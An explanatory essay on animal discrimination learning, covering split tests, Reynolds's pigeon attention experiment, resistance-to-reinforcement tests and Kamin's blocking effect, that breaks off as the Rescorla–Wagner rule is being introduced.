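# Green or triangular? How to tell which of two correlated features a trained animal or network has learned

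## The problem and the test that answers it

Animals learn to tell objects apart when choosing some brings food and choosing others does not. Psychologists call this discrimination learning, and since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs they have used it to find out what animals perceive and remember. But the objects that bring food usually differ from the others in several ways at once, and an animal can succeed by using any one of these differences, so its success doesn't show which one it learned. The same problem arises with artificial neural networks, which also learn from examples.

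A pigeon gets food for pecking a green triangle and nothing for pecking a red square. After some practice, it pecks the triangle nearly every time and ignores the square. It may have learned to choose green triangles, green things of any shape, or triangles of any colour. Any of these rules would have earned it the same food.

In the psychology of conditioning, the food is a reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. The green triangle is the S+, the stimulus in whose presence responding is reinforced, and the red square is the S−, the stimulus in whose presence it is not. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, a 2025 study, the birds saw an S+ and an S− on a touchscreen, and a peck on the S+ brought one food pellet. A feature is a property of a stimulus, such as its colour or shape. The green triangle is a compound,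 because it has two features that could each signal food. In this training the two features are coextensive, meaning that every green object is a triangle and every triangle is green.

### Six rules that fit the same training

Two colours and two shapes make four possible objects: a green triangle, a green square, a red triangle and a red square. The pigeon has met only the green triangle and the red square. At least six rules fit what it does with them:

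- choose anything green;
- choose any triangle;
- choose anything that is green or a triangle, or both;
- choose only what is both green and a triangle;
- avoid anything red, and choose the rest;
- avoid any square, and choose the rest.

A bird that follows any of these rules pecks the green triangle and leaves the red square alone. It could also be going by corners or brightness, since a triangle has fewer corners than a square and a green patch may be brighter than a red one.

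### Why the reward record cannot decide between them

The food depends only on which object the bird pecks. The trainer, or the machine that runs the trials, cannot observe why the bird pecked it. The bird therefore gets the same food for pecking the green triangle whether it was responding to the colour or the shape.

Suppose one bird chooses by colour and another by shape, and both get the same trials in the same order. On every trial the two rules pick out the same object, so the birds make the same peck and get the same result. Their records are identical, and nobody could tell from a record which bird it came from.

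In symbols, let *T* be the set of objects used in training, and let *f* and *g* be two rules that each assign "peck" or "leave" to every object *x*. Let *r*(*x*, *a*) be the reward for doing *a* when *x* appears. If *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*, then *r*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) for every *x* in *T*, so the two rules earn the same total reward over any series of trials with those objects. A thousand more trials with the green triangle and the red square would not help to tell the rules apart, because both predict the same response on every trial. Someone who thought colour twice as likely as shape before the training should still think so afterwards.

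The bird's early mistakes do not help separate color from shape. When the bird pecks the red square and gets nothing, the result counts equally against pecking red things and against pecking squares.

This argument concerns only the record, and the pigeon may well have learned a definite rule. Its eyes or its past experience may lead it to learn about colour faster than about shape. But the rule cannot have come from a difference in reward between the two features, because there was none.

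Fodor uses this example to argue that reinforcement cannot settle what is learned. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, accepts that the training leaves the question open, but replies that one then does further experiments to see which feature the animal is using, which he calls "perfectly normal science".

### The split test

The further experiment uses the objects that the training left out. The red triangle has the trained shape but not the trained colour, and the green square has the reverse. A test with such objects is called a split test.

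A bird that either pecks or leaves each of four objects can show sixteen patterns of behaviour. Training fixes its responses to two of the objects, since it pecks the green triangle and leaves the red square. Four patterns remain, which differ in how the bird responds to the two new objects. The table below gives invented results for five birds. Each bird saw each object 20 times, one object at a time, and the numbers show how often it pecked.

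| Bird | Green triangle | Red square | Red triangle | Green square | Rules that predict the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 2 | 18 | Choose green; avoid red |
| B | 20 | 0 | 17 | 1 | Choose triangles; avoid squares |
| C | 19 | 1 | 18 | 17 | Choose either |
| D | 19 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Choose only both |
| E | 19 | 1 | 14 | 6 | None of the six exactly |

The birds respond almost identically to the two training objects but very differently to the new ones. Bird A's pecks fall from 19 to 2 when the triangle is red instead of green, but only to 18 when the green object is a square instead of a triangle. Psychologists describe such a result in terms of stimulus control, the degree to which behaviour changes when a feature is changed or removed. Colour has strong control over Bird A's pecking, and shape has almost none.

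The test does not separate choosing green from avoiding red, because every object in it is either green or red. A blue triangle would separate them for Bird A, which should ignore it if it seeks out green and peck it if it only avoids red. Bird B needs a third shape, such as a green circle, which it should ignore if it looks for triangles and peck if it avoids squares. Bird C may be choosing whatever is green or triangular, or it may be pecking everything except red squares. It should ignore a blue circle in the first case and peck it in the second.

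Bird D is harder to interpret. It may have learned that only the combination is rewarded, or it may be holding back from anything that looks unfamiliar. Animals extend a learned response to stimuli that resemble the trained one, but respond less as the resemblance weakens. Psychologists call this generalisation. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, describes a simple case in which Pavlov gave a dog food after a luminous circle but not after a luminous square. The dog responded to both shapes at first, and salivated to the circle alone only after enough training. Later experimenters measured the effect more finely, for instance by training pigeons on a light of one wavelength and then showing them others. Honig and Urcuioli (1981) review twenty-five years of such research in *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*. A sensible check for Bird D would be to show it a green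 triangle that differs from the trained one in a way that should not matter, such as size. If the bird refuses that as well, unfamiliarity is the likelier explanation.

Bird E fits none of the six rules, which are all-or-nothing. Both features may influence its behaviour on each trial, shape more than colour, or it may go by shape on most trials and by colour on others. We can't tell which from the totals. Averages over several birds can also mislead, so it is safer to look at each bird's results separately. Birds A and B together average 9.5 pecks at each of the new objects, which looks like equal use of colour and shape, although neither bird uses the two equally.

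An experimenter could also show the red triangle and the green square together and let the bird pick. This quickly shows which feature is stronger but shows less about the weaker one, because a bird that knows nothing about shape and one that knows a little may both pick the green square every time.

### Why test trials usually bring no food

If food depended on the bird's choice during a split test, the test itself would train the bird. Suppose the experimenter gave food for pecks at the red triangle but not for pecks at the green square. Those trials would teach the bird to go by shape, and a bird that began the test with a colour rule might finish it with a different one.

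The usual solution is to give no food on test trials. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, trained pigeons on compounds of form and colour, then presented each form and each colour separately without reinforcement. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, a 2023 pigeon study, used test choice trials that matched those in training except that none ended in food.

But withholding food during the test makes responding fade, a process known as extinction. An object shown late in the test may therefore get fewer pecks than one shown early, whatever its colour or shape, so the experimenter has to mix the order. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026) notes from earlier research that extinction also makes responding more variable, which makes the differences the test is meant to reveal harder to detect. The animal also learns from unrewarded trials. A pigeon that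 pecks enough red triangles without getting food will learn that red triangles bring none.

Experimenters therefore keep such tests short. The 2023 study used two sessions of ten free-choice trials each. Experimenters can also mix in rewarded trials. In the 2025 touchscreen study, every session included the same familiar pair of stimuli, whose S+ always brought food, partly to keep the birds working while a newer pair went through extinction.

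A different approach is to reward every choice on test trials. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, taught six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories by pecking one of two buttons. One circle in each pattern always matched the category. Of the other four, three matched it and one belonged to the opposite category. On some test trials the researchers removed the reliable circle or showed it alone, and on others they combined it with circles that mostly belonged to the opposite category. They mixed 36 test trials with 120 ordinary ones. On the test trials they gave food whichever button the bird pecked, so that the test would not teach it a correct answer.

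This keeps the birds responding, but it requires two buttons. With a single key and one object at a time, food for every peck would teach the bird to peck at everything. Even with two buttons, the food may strengthen whatever habit the bird brought to the test, though the risk is probably small over a handful of trials. Researchers can avoid this problem in an artificial network by switching off its learning during the test.

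### The older dispute over "what is learned"

The phrase "what is learned" has a history in psychology, mostly in studies of rats in mazes. According to *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (2018), the main dispute in behavioural psychology in the early twentieth century was over what animals learn. Clark Hull held that a rat acquires habits, in which a stimulus triggers a response such as a right turn. Edward Tolman held that it learns where the food is, and Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him with exposing how vague the stimulus-response account was. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes the maze meant to settle the dispute, which had four arms in the shape of a cross. A rat that always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm can succeed by heading for the same place or by turning right. If the experimenter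 then starts it from the south arm, heading for the same place takes it west and turning right takes it east. This is a split test with place and turn instead of colour and shape. The early results conflicted. Tolman's laboratory found that rats learned to go to a place faster than they learned to make a turn, while Hugh Blodgett and a colleague, who used a plainer room and moved its one landmark for the test, found that most of their rats kept making the same turn. In 1952 Howard Kendler called the question a theoretical blind alley because he believed experiments could not resolve it. His complaint has some force against claims about a hidden inner state, but much less against the narrower claim that a particular cue controls the rat's choice, which a test from the opposite arm can check. By 1957 Frank Restle had concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners,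 but use whatever relevant cues the maze and their senses provide.

Goodman reports that when rats in the cross-shaped maze start from the opposite arm, most go to the old place after limited training, but most repeat the old turn after extensive training. The start and the food stayed in the same places throughout training, so both habits led to the food on every run. More training of the same kind can therefore change what an animal has learned, even though the rewards do not favour the change and it cannot be seen in the record of successful runs.

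## Pigeons trained on a white triangle on red

The psychologist George Reynolds published the best-known experiment of this kind in a short 1961 paper, *Attention in the Pigeon*. His two pigeons each pecked at a key, a small disc on which he could project pictures. Vila and Monroy (2015) describe the procedure in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*. For three minutes at a time, the key showed either a white triangle on a red background, when pecking could bring food, or a white circle on a green background, when pecking brought nothing.

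Even during the triangle periods, most pecks went unrewarded. A pigeon got food only for its first peck after an unpredictable wait, averaging three minutes. A pigeon on such a schedule pecks steadily because it can't tell when the next food is due, and the experimenter can use its rate of pecking to measure stimulus control.

Form and colour were redundant in this training, since the birds could use either one alone to predict when pecking would bring food. After six sessions Reynolds stopped the food and showed the four parts separately: the white triangle on black, the white circle on black, a plain red key and a plain green key. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at the red key. Vila and Monroy put the second bird's rate at zero for both white forms. Neither bird pecked much at the circle or the green key.

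Reynolds used these results to define attention in a way an experimenter could test. On his definition, an animal attends to an aspect of its surroundings if changing or removing that aspect alone changes its behaviour. The idea came from B. F. Skinner, and it makes attention a form of stimulus control, regardless of where the bird is looking. By this standard one pigeon attended to the triangle and the other to red. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of an S+, even though all of them are present whenever a peck brings food.

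### Same training, different birds

The two pigeons had the same training but developed different habits. Vila and Monroy note that Reynolds gave no experimental reason for the difference. The birds may have differed in what they had learned before, or in which part of the key they looked at early on. Whatever the cause, nobody could have predicted what either bird would do in the test from the training schedule alone.

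Reynolds's two birds show that such a difference is possible, but two are too few to tell how common it is. Vila and Monroy describe three similar later experiments in which colour tended to control pigeons' pecking more than form did, so Reynolds's triangle bird may have been unusual. Another experiment by Reynolds suggests that a pigeon's use of form is not a fixed trait. He added a lamp beside the key and made food depend on the triangle when the lamp was green and on the colour red when the lamp was yellow. Whether form controlled the birds' pecking then came to depend on the lamp.

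Vila and Monroy ran a version of the experiment with four psychology students, who had to escape from a virtual Maya temple before it collapsed. The exit was a hidden spot inside the right-angled corner of a triangle on the screen. A purple Maya glyph stood just outside that corner, so students could find the exit from either the angle or the glyph. When the researchers tested each cue alone, all four students relied more on the glyph. In a second experiment, they changed the colouring of the glyphs, and the angle became the stronger cue. People with the same training can evidently come to rely on the same feature, and changing how one feature looks can change which one they rely on.

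### Whether a bird that does not peck has learned nothing

The test cannot show whether the bird that pecked at red had learned anything about the triangle. A bird with no knowledge of form should treat the triangle and the circle alike, and this bird did, since it pecked at neither. But a bird that had learned a little about the triangle, though too little to make it peck, would also have scored zero on both. Comparing two scores at the bottom of the scale cannot distinguish these cases, a problem that Vila and Monroy raise and credit to an earlier critic.

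Suppose a bird pecks only when the strengths of the features on the key add up to more than 5, and that training has given red a strength of 8, the triangle 3 and the circle 0. The bird pecks at the red triangle (11) and at plain red (8), but not at the triangle on black (3) or the circle on black (0). In the test it behaves like a bird that learned only about colour, even though it has also learned something about the triangle.

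A pigeon might not peck at a white triangle on black for other reasons. The black background is new to it, which may be enough to put it off. The bird may also have learned not to peck at a dark key, whatever is drawn on it, because in some experiments the key goes dark between stimuli, when no food is available.

An experimenter could avoid black by putting the triangle on green, which would be closer to the swapped objects described earlier. But the bird has learned that green means no food, so if it refuses the triangle on green, the color may be the reason.

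### Rewarding the feature that the bird ignored

Wilkie and Masson re-examined Reynolds's conclusion in 1976. In their unrewarded test, colour had the stronger control, as in the other later studies. They then added what psychologists call a resistance-to-reinforcement test, which Vila and Monroy trace to work by Eliot Hearst in 1972. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the bird on a compound, such as a white triangle on red.
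2. Show the parts separately without food, and find the part that the bird ignores.
3. Show that part alone again, but now give food for pecking it, and do the same with a comparison stimulus.
4. Compare how quickly, or how much, the bird comes to peck at each.

Step 3 breaks the rule that a test should not teach the animal anything, because it measures how quickly the bird learns. If the bird already knows something about the triangle, it should need less new training to start pecking it. In the invented example, suppose the bird makes a stray peck now and then, and each piece of food adds 1 to the strength of the form on the key. The triangle starts at 3 and passes the threshold of 5 after three pieces of food. The circle starts at 0 and needs six. The speed of learning reveals a difference that could not be seen when neither form drew any pecks. The name of the test comes from the opposite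 case, in which a stimulus has become a signal for no food and the bird is slow to start pecking it even when pecking earns food.

According to Vila and Monroy, Wilkie and Masson used this test and found that both parts of the compound could control pecking. They concluded that a lack of pecking in the usual test did not reliably show what the birds had attended to.

If a bird starts pecking at the old S+ form sooner than at the old S− form, it may have learned to peck the S+ form, or it may have learned not to peck the S− form. Comparing each with a form the bird has never seen can separate these possibilities.

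Kendall and Mills (1979) used such a form in *Attention in the Pigeon: Testing for Excitatory and Inhibitory Control by the Weak Elements*. A feature has excitatory control if it makes pecking more likely, and inhibitory control if it makes pecking less likely. Some of the pigeons learned to peck at a form on a coloured background (S+) and not at a plain key of another colour (S−). The rest learned the reverse. For every bird, S+ and S− differed in both the colour of the key and the presence of the form, so either feature alone was enough to tell them apart.

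In the test without food, the birds that had the form in their S+ pecked most at the whole compound, less at its colour alone, and less again at the form on a dark key. They hardly pecked at the negative colour, even with the S+ form added to it. The form therefore seemed to have only weak control over pecking when it appeared on its own. But the birds pecked less when it was removed from the compound, which counts as attention to the form by Reynolds's definition. This drop isn't decisive evidence, because a plain key also looks a little unfamiliar to a bird that has always seen a form on it.

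The resistance-to-reinforcement test gave clearer results. When pecking at a form now produced food, these birds pecked more at the S+ form than at the novel one, so they had learned something about the S+ form even though it had drawn few pecks when shown alone. Birds that had the form in their S− should have pecked more at the novel form if they had learned to hold back from the S− form, but they did not reliably do so. Kendall and Mills concluded that the form in a compound S+ gains some excitatory control, but the form in a compound S− gains no inhibitory control. Vila and Monroy report the second finding as a case of inhibition, but Kendall and Mills's own published summary is inconsistent with that reading.

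The other group makes it less likely that the S+ form did better than the novel one merely because the birds had seen it before. Birds in that group had also seen their form many times, and it had no clear advantage over a new one. Familiarity could still have helped the S− form while inhibition held it back by about the same amount, but that would be a coincidence. Kendall and Mills also worried that darkening the key between the S+ and S− periods in their first experiment might by itself have taught the birds not to peck at a form on a dark background. They repeated the experiment, darkening the whole chamber instead, and the main findings were the same.

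These results are compatible with Reynolds's definition, which concerns behaviour and applies to his test as well as to any other. But they count against inferring that a bird learned nothing about a feature because that feature did not make it peck. Colour was still the stronger feature for Kendall and Mills's birds, so their attention was partly selective. A later section discusses why a strong feature might weaken learning about a weaker one.

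### Seeds of two colours

Another way to compare two trained features is a conflict test, in which each feature indicates a different choice and the animal must pick one.

Delius and Delius (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, describe an early experiment of this sort that used food as the stimulus. It began in 1972 at Durham University, after students became interested in the fussy eating habits of a pigeon at a local fish and chip shop. The experimenters pushed two strips of wood into a pigeon's cage. Each strip held five brown seeds, arranged in a *z* on one and a + on the other. The seeds in one pattern were loose, so the bird could eat them, while those in the other were glued down. The *z* was edible for two pigeons and the + for two others.

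At this stage the arrangement of the seeds was the only relevant feature, and the birds learned it slowly. After 12 sessions of 30 trials each, all four pecked first at the loose seeds on at least 70 per cent of trials. The experimenters then switched to white seeds dyed red or blue, with one colour for each pattern, so the birds could use either feature to choose correctly. Within four more sessions they chose correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

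For the conflict test, both the *z* and the + contained a mixture of red and blue seeds. A bird that chose by pattern should have pecked at any seed in the formerly edible pattern, while one that chose by colour should have looked for seeds of the formerly edible colour in either pattern. The pigeons chose by colour and mostly ignored the pattern. The experimenters also had difficulty retraining them to choose between the mixed patterns by shape.

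This result is striking because the birds had already learned to use the pattern before any colour was added. Delius and Delius suggest that colour may have taken precedence because each seed has its own colour, while the pattern belongs to the whole group. A pigeon eats one seed at a time, so it can use colour right where it pecks. But they call these experiments preliminary, and the pigeons pecked too fast for them to follow seed by seed.

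A conflict test, like any direct choice between two features, reveals little about the weaker one. The Durham pigeons must once have known something about the patterns, since they had chosen by them. The mixed seeds show that colour outweighed this knowledge, but not whether the birds had lost it. Their trouble going back to shape suggests that little of it was still usable.

A shape can also contain more than one feature. In tests with only some of the seeds in place, Delius and Delius found signs that the birds responded to the overall arrangement, and weaker signs that they could tell the patterns apart by a single seed position that differed between them. In a later study, they trained six pigeons to choose between two patterns on a grid of 35 small red lights. Each pattern had 13 lights, one arranged like a Z and the other like a cross. Any light that was lit in only one pattern was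 enough to identify it, so what an experimenter would call one shape contained many redundant features.

The researchers then tested the birds on 84 pairs of altered patterns without food. The birds tended to choose patterns that shared many lights with the rewarded one and few with the unrewarded one, and an index of this overlap correlated at 0.74 with their choices. Different birds had used different lights. Averaging over the birds made eight lights from one pattern and six from the other seem to matter most, and these lights formed neat clusters. The researchers call the clusters "a mere averaging mirage", since they did not appear in the results for individual pigeons.

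### One feature or several

In every study with redundant features so far, the animal could use one feature and ignore the rest. *Multiple feature use in pigeons' category discrimination* places Reynolds's experiment and much of the older research in this group, and contrasts them with designs in which no single feature predicts food perfectly but several together do.

The 2026 study by Castro and colleagues, which used patterns of five coloured circles, lies between the two. All five circles were relevant, but a bird could sort every training pattern correctly by the one reliable circle alone. Each of the other four matched in three of the four patterns in a category, so a bird that used only one of them would be right 75 per cent of the time, and a bird that went by the majority of the four would always be right. Together, the four were therefore redundant with the reliable circle, although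 none of them could replace it alone.

The test patterns that set the reliable circle against most of the others are conflict tests, and a bird's choices on them reveal whether it depends on the one circle or on the general look of the pattern. To estimate how much each circle counted for each bird, the researchers fitted a model of categorisation by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. It assumes that the bird remembers the training patterns and judges a new one by its similarity to them. For patterns of this kind the distance between a new pattern and a remembered one can be written as

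*d* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ + *w*₄*m*₄ + *w*₅*m*₅,

where each *m* is 0 if the two patterns have the same circle in that position and 1 if they do not. The weights *w*, which here add up to 1, stand for the attention that the bird gives to each position. Similarity falls off with distance as *e*^(−*cd*), where a larger *c* means that the bird tells patterns apart more sharply. If the bird has no general preference for either button, the probability that it chooses category A is its total similarity to the A patterns divided by its total similarity to all eight training patterns.

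A test pattern might have the reliable circle from A, one other circle from A and three from B. With *c* set to 10, the model predicts that a bird with all its weight on the reliable circle will choose A almost every time. If the bird spreads its weight equally over the five circles, the prediction drops to about 28 per cent. The researchers can therefore estimate a bird's weights from its choices on many such patterns. They also recorded where on the pattern each bird pecked before choosing, as a second sign of what it was attending to.

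Castro and colleagues report that three of the six birds relied mainly or exclusively on the most relevant feature, while the other three tended to use several. All six had reached 90 per cent accuracy in both categories before the final tests, so their training scores did not show this difference.

The birds are slightly harder to compare than in Reynolds's experiment, because there were three sets of patterns, with two birds on each, and the colours and the position of the reliable circle varied from set to set. Some of the variation among the birds may come from that. *Selective and distributed attention in human and pigeon category learning* (Castro, Savic and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, reported more uniform results. It used seven features, one fully reliable and six not. Most human adults concentrated on the reliable feature as much as the model allows, while pigeons tended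 to spread their attention over several. Together, the two studies make it hard to defend any general claim that pigeons learn one feature at a time, or that they always learn them all.

The same question arises in practical work with monkeys. In *Individualized Target Training Facilitated Transfer of Group Housed Capuchin Monkeys*, Brando, Basom and colleagues (2021) wanted ten capuchins to walk into test cubicles voluntarily. They gave each monkey its own target, a laminated card of a particular colour and shape, and rewarded it with food for touching and following the target. In this part of the study each monkey saw only its own target. Colour and shape were both present on every rewarded trial, but the monkey didn't have to use either, because touching whatever the trainer held up would have earned the same food. Brando and colleagues note that the training could not show whether colour,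 shape or the combination of the two controlled the response.

The researchers then let seven of the monkeys choose among their own target, other animals' targets and new ones. All seven picked their own more often than chance on the first trial, before the new task could have taught them to. Five went on to reach the standard of more than 83 per cent correct on three test days in a row. So the monkeys had learned more than to touch any card, though their earlier training had required nothing more. The researchers had also matched the brightness of the targets on the touch screen so that it could not serve as a clue.

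A monkey that goes by colour alone will score above chance whenever the other targets have different colours, so a score above chance does not show which features it knew. Testing this requires trials in which a rival target shares one feature with the monkey's own. If its target were a red star, it could reject a blue star only by colour and a red square only by shape. In four cases a capuchin's target had the same shape as another animal's but a different colour, and in one case it had the same colour but a different shape. A monkey that reliably chose its own target against both kinds of rival would have to know both features, or to know the target as a whole.

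### The compound as a stimulus of its own

In configural learning, an animal treats a combination of features as a stimulus of its own, with an associative strength that the separate features do not have. Someone who enjoys coffee with milk, but neither drink by itself, responds to the combination in this way.

In a split test, a purely configural learner should respond to the trained compound and to neither of its halves. Reynolds's pigeons did not behave this way, because each pecked at one half. But low scores on both halves would not prove configural learning, because unfamiliarity can also produce them, as with the invented Bird D. A response threshold can too, as in the earlier example. If red and the triangle each have a strength of 3 and the bird pecks only above 5, it will peck at the triangle on red (6) but at neither half (3 each), even though it has learned the two features separately.

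This ambiguity affects any task in which the animal must respond to one combination and refuse the rest. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research on behaviour, describes an example in which pigeons had to pick out one compound among 16. Four features were relevant, and a bird that ignored any one of them would have confused the correct compound with another. All the birds learned the task. When the difference in one feature was larger, they learned faster but paid less attention to the other features. This shows that pigeons can use four features at once when they have to, but a bird could also solve the task by adding up the strengths of the four features and responding only when the total passed a high threshold.

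A different arrangement of rewards does exclude simple addition. Born, Snow and Herbert (1969), in *Conditional discrimination learning in the pigeon*, trained four pigeons with four displays that combined colour and form. Pecking brought food for two of the displays and never for the other two, and they chose the rewarded pair so that neither colour nor form alone predicted food. Suppose, for illustration, that the red triangle and the green circle bring food, while the red circle and the green triangle do not. Each colour and each form then brings food half the time.

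Let *R*, *G*, *T* and *C* be the strengths of red, green, triangle and circle, and let the bird peck whenever a display's total exceeds a threshold *k*. To peck at both rewarded displays, it needs *R* + *T* > *k* and *G* + *C* > *k*, which together give *R* + *G* + *T* + *C* > 2*k*. To refuse the other two, it needs *R* + *C* ≤ *k* and *G* + *T* ≤ *k*, which together give *R* + *G* + *T* + *C* ≤ 2*k*. These two results contradict each other, so no set of strengths for the separate features will work. A bird that solves this problem must be using the combinations, either by treating each one as a separate stimulus or by letting the colour determine what the form means.

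Even so, success on such a task shows what pigeons can do when the food depends on combinations, and Reynolds's birds didn't need to learn combinations to get food. Some theories of conditioning hold that animals store every compound as a whole anyway, and respond to a part only to the extent that it resembles the stored whole. On that view, the bird that pecked at plain red did so because, to that bird, a red key resembled the original white triangle on red more closely than a white triangle on black did. The same pecks fit a bird that had learned about red as a separate feature. Reynolds's test can therefore identify which part controlled each bird's pecking, but not whether the bird had stored the parts or the whole.

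## Rats that already knew one feature

Earlier learning may explain why Reynolds's two pigeons came to rely on different features. An experimenter can study its effect by training animals on one feature alone, adding a second feature that predicts the same outcome, and then testing the second feature by itself.

*Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning* (vom Saal, 1967) describes an experiment that Karl Lashley ran with four rats in 1942. The rats had to jump from a stand towards whichever of two doors had the larger circle. Once a rat had made 20 correct choices in a row, Lashley replaced the large circle with a large triangle, so that size and shape both marked the correct door. After 200 of these trials, he ran two tests. When the triangle and the circle had the same area, the rats kept jumping to the same side, wherever the triangle was. When they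 had to choose between a large circle and a small triangle, they chose the large circle. Lashley concluded that the rats had not learned about shape, despite having had the opportunity to.

The experiment had no group of rats that started with the large triangle and the small circle. As vom Saal points out, without such a group we can't tell whether the earlier training on size kept the rats from learning about shape. Even without that training, they might have gone by size if the difference in size was easier to see. Lashley assumed that 200 trials were enough because rats usually learn to tell a triangle from a circle in fewer than 100, but they do so when shape is the only difference they can use. In his tests, a strong habit of jumping to one side or a strong preference for the larger figure could also hide a little knowledge of shape.

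### Noise first, then noise and light

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, supplied the missing comparison. According to Theodor (1965), he first reported what he called the blocking effect in 1964. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes the experimental designs in full.

Kamin's rats first learned to press a bar for occasional food. Then, four times a day while they were pressing, a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. The signal was a noise, an overhead light in the otherwise dark chamber, or both together. The shock came whatever the rat did. Psychologists call it a reinforcement all the same, because it strengthens the rat's response to the signal. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin could measure what it had learned by counting presses:

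suppression ratio = presses during the signal ÷ (presses before the signal + presses during the signal)

Both counts cover three minutes. A rat that presses 40 times before the signal and 40 times during it has a ratio of 0.50, which means the signal has no effect. If it presses 10 times during the signal, its ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20. If it stops altogether, the ratio is 0. A low ratio therefore indicates strong learning.

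At the end of training, Kamin turned on the light alone, without a shock. The table shows the median ratios on the first test trial. Each group in these experiments had 8 to 20 rats.

| Training, with the number of trials | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together (8) | 0.05 |
| Noise (16), then noise and light together (8) | 0.45 |
| Noise and light together (8), then noise (16) | 0.25 |
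| Noise (24) | 0.44 |

Rats that began with the compound nearly stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats that had already learned about the noise hardly slowed down, although the light had come before the shock just as often for them. Their ratio was about the same as that of rats that had never seen the light paired with a shock.

The rats in the third row had the same trials as those in the second, but in the opposite order. They feared the light more than the second group did, so the total amount of training with the noise cannot explain the block. They showed less fear than the first group because four days had passed since their last trial with the light, an explanation Kamin confirmed with further groups. The delay should have reduced the difference between them and the blocked rats, but a clear difference remained.

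Training on the light first also blocked learning about the noise. Kamin reports in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* that rats given 24 compound trials instead of 8 still had a ratio of 0.45. With only 4 earlier trials on the noise instead of 16, the ratio was 0.26, a partial block. Kamin prevented the block by extinguishing the fear of the noise before the compound trials.

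### Whether the rats noticed the light

Rats already trained with the noise were evidently disturbed when Kamin added the light. This ruled out his initial idea that the noise would hold a rat's attention so firmly that it would not notice the light. In 153 rats that had had 16 trials with the noice, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first compound trial, before that trial's shock could have had any effect. The ratio rose in 106 rats, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 30.

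The rats could also learn about the light quickly when it signalled something new. Kamin left out the shock for one group as soon as he added the light. After one such trial, the ratio for the compound was 0.31, while it was still 0.02 in a group that heard the noise alone without a shock.

To look for weaker learning about a blocked light, Kamin gave rats four trials in which the light alone came before the shock, and measured how fast they learned. This works the same way as the resistance-to-reinforcement test used with pigeons. Rats that had seen the light in eight compound trials had a median ratio of 0.28 over the four trials, against 0.38 for rats that had only heard the noise. The first group had therefore learned a little about the light. But a third group, which had seen the light in one compound trial, also had a ratio of 0.28, so the seven additional compound trials had added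 nothing that Kamin could detect.

In these trials the light was redundant, because the noise already predicted the shock. To make the light informative, Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light. The block largely disappeared, with a ratio of 0.14. Rats that received the strong shock from the beginning had a ratio of 0.36, so the increase was the main reason the block disappeared.

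To explain all these results, Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a signal only when the outcome surprises it. Rats that already expected a shock after the noise learned almost nothing about the light when the shock was the usual strength, but the stronger shock surprised them, so they did learn about it.

### Pigeons trained on colour before sound

Vom Saal worked at McMaster under Herbert Jenkins, and the two later published an article on the research. He trained pigeons with food instead of shock. In the first stage, six birds learned to peck a pale red key and to leave a pale green one alone. In the second, a tone accompanied the red key and a noise accompanied the green one, so the birds could go by colour or by sound. Six other birds skipped the first stage. Twelve more saw only the red key in the first stage. Six of them could earn food from it on every trial, and the other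 six could do so on a random half of the trials.

The test combined three sounds (tone, noise and silence) with three key colours (red, green and white), without food. To measure control by sound, vom Saal divided the number of pecks during the tone by the total during the tone and the noise. A bird that ignores sound scores 0.5, and one that pecks only during the tone scores 1. The birds trained on colour first averaged 0.58, excluding one that never learned the colours, and those without a first stage averaged 0.75. The birds that had always earned food from the red key averaged 0.90, and those that had earned it half the time averaged 0.72. Earlier training on colour had therefore reduced learning about sound, but simply having pecked at a red key before had not.

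Blocking was less complete than Kamin found, and the birds varied. Scores in the group without a first stage ranged from 0.58 to 0.98, so some birds hardly used the sound even though no earlier training had blocked it.

A strong preference for red might also have hidden what a bird knew about sound. If a bird pecks as fast as it can at red and never at green, sound can't change its pecking rate. Vom Saal therefore looked separately at trials with a white key, where the birds pecked at a moderate rate. Sound still affected the birds trained on colour less than it affected either group that had seen only red. The effect was also smaller than in the birds without a first stage, but that difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

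One explanation vom Saal considers is that these birds had stopped making mistakes. During the second stage they completed between 2 and 43 unrewarded runs of four pecks, while every other bird completed at least 49. If a bird learns what the noise means by pecking during it and getting nothing, a bird that already avoids green has few chances to learn this.

Johnson and Cumming (1968), in *Some Determiners of Attention*, ran three experiments with 13 pigeons, using compounds whose features both appeared on the key. They trained the birds on one discrimination alone, either before or after training them on the compound. They concluded that a bird's attention to a feature depends on how well it has already learned to tell that feature from others. If so, an experimenter can decide in advance which feature will control a bird's pecking.

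In an earlier experiment, Johnson used the tilt of a white line and the colour behind it as the two features. Vom Saal calculated the same kind of score for these birds as for his own, measuring how strongly colour controlled their pecking. The score was 0.93 after compound training alone and 0.64 when long training on the line came first. In an experiment by Miles, earlier training on the brightness of the key lowered the score for a tone from 0.89 to 0.55. Chase found a smaller drop, from 0.65 to 0.56, with only weak statistical evidence for it. Of the three, only Chase gave her comparison birds a first stage of training too, in which neither feature predicted food. Earlier training of any kind may therefore have caused some of the larger drops, though vom Saal warns that the experiments differed in many other ways.

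### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into a formula. After each trial, the associative strength of every feature that was present changes by

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*).

The symbols have these meanings:

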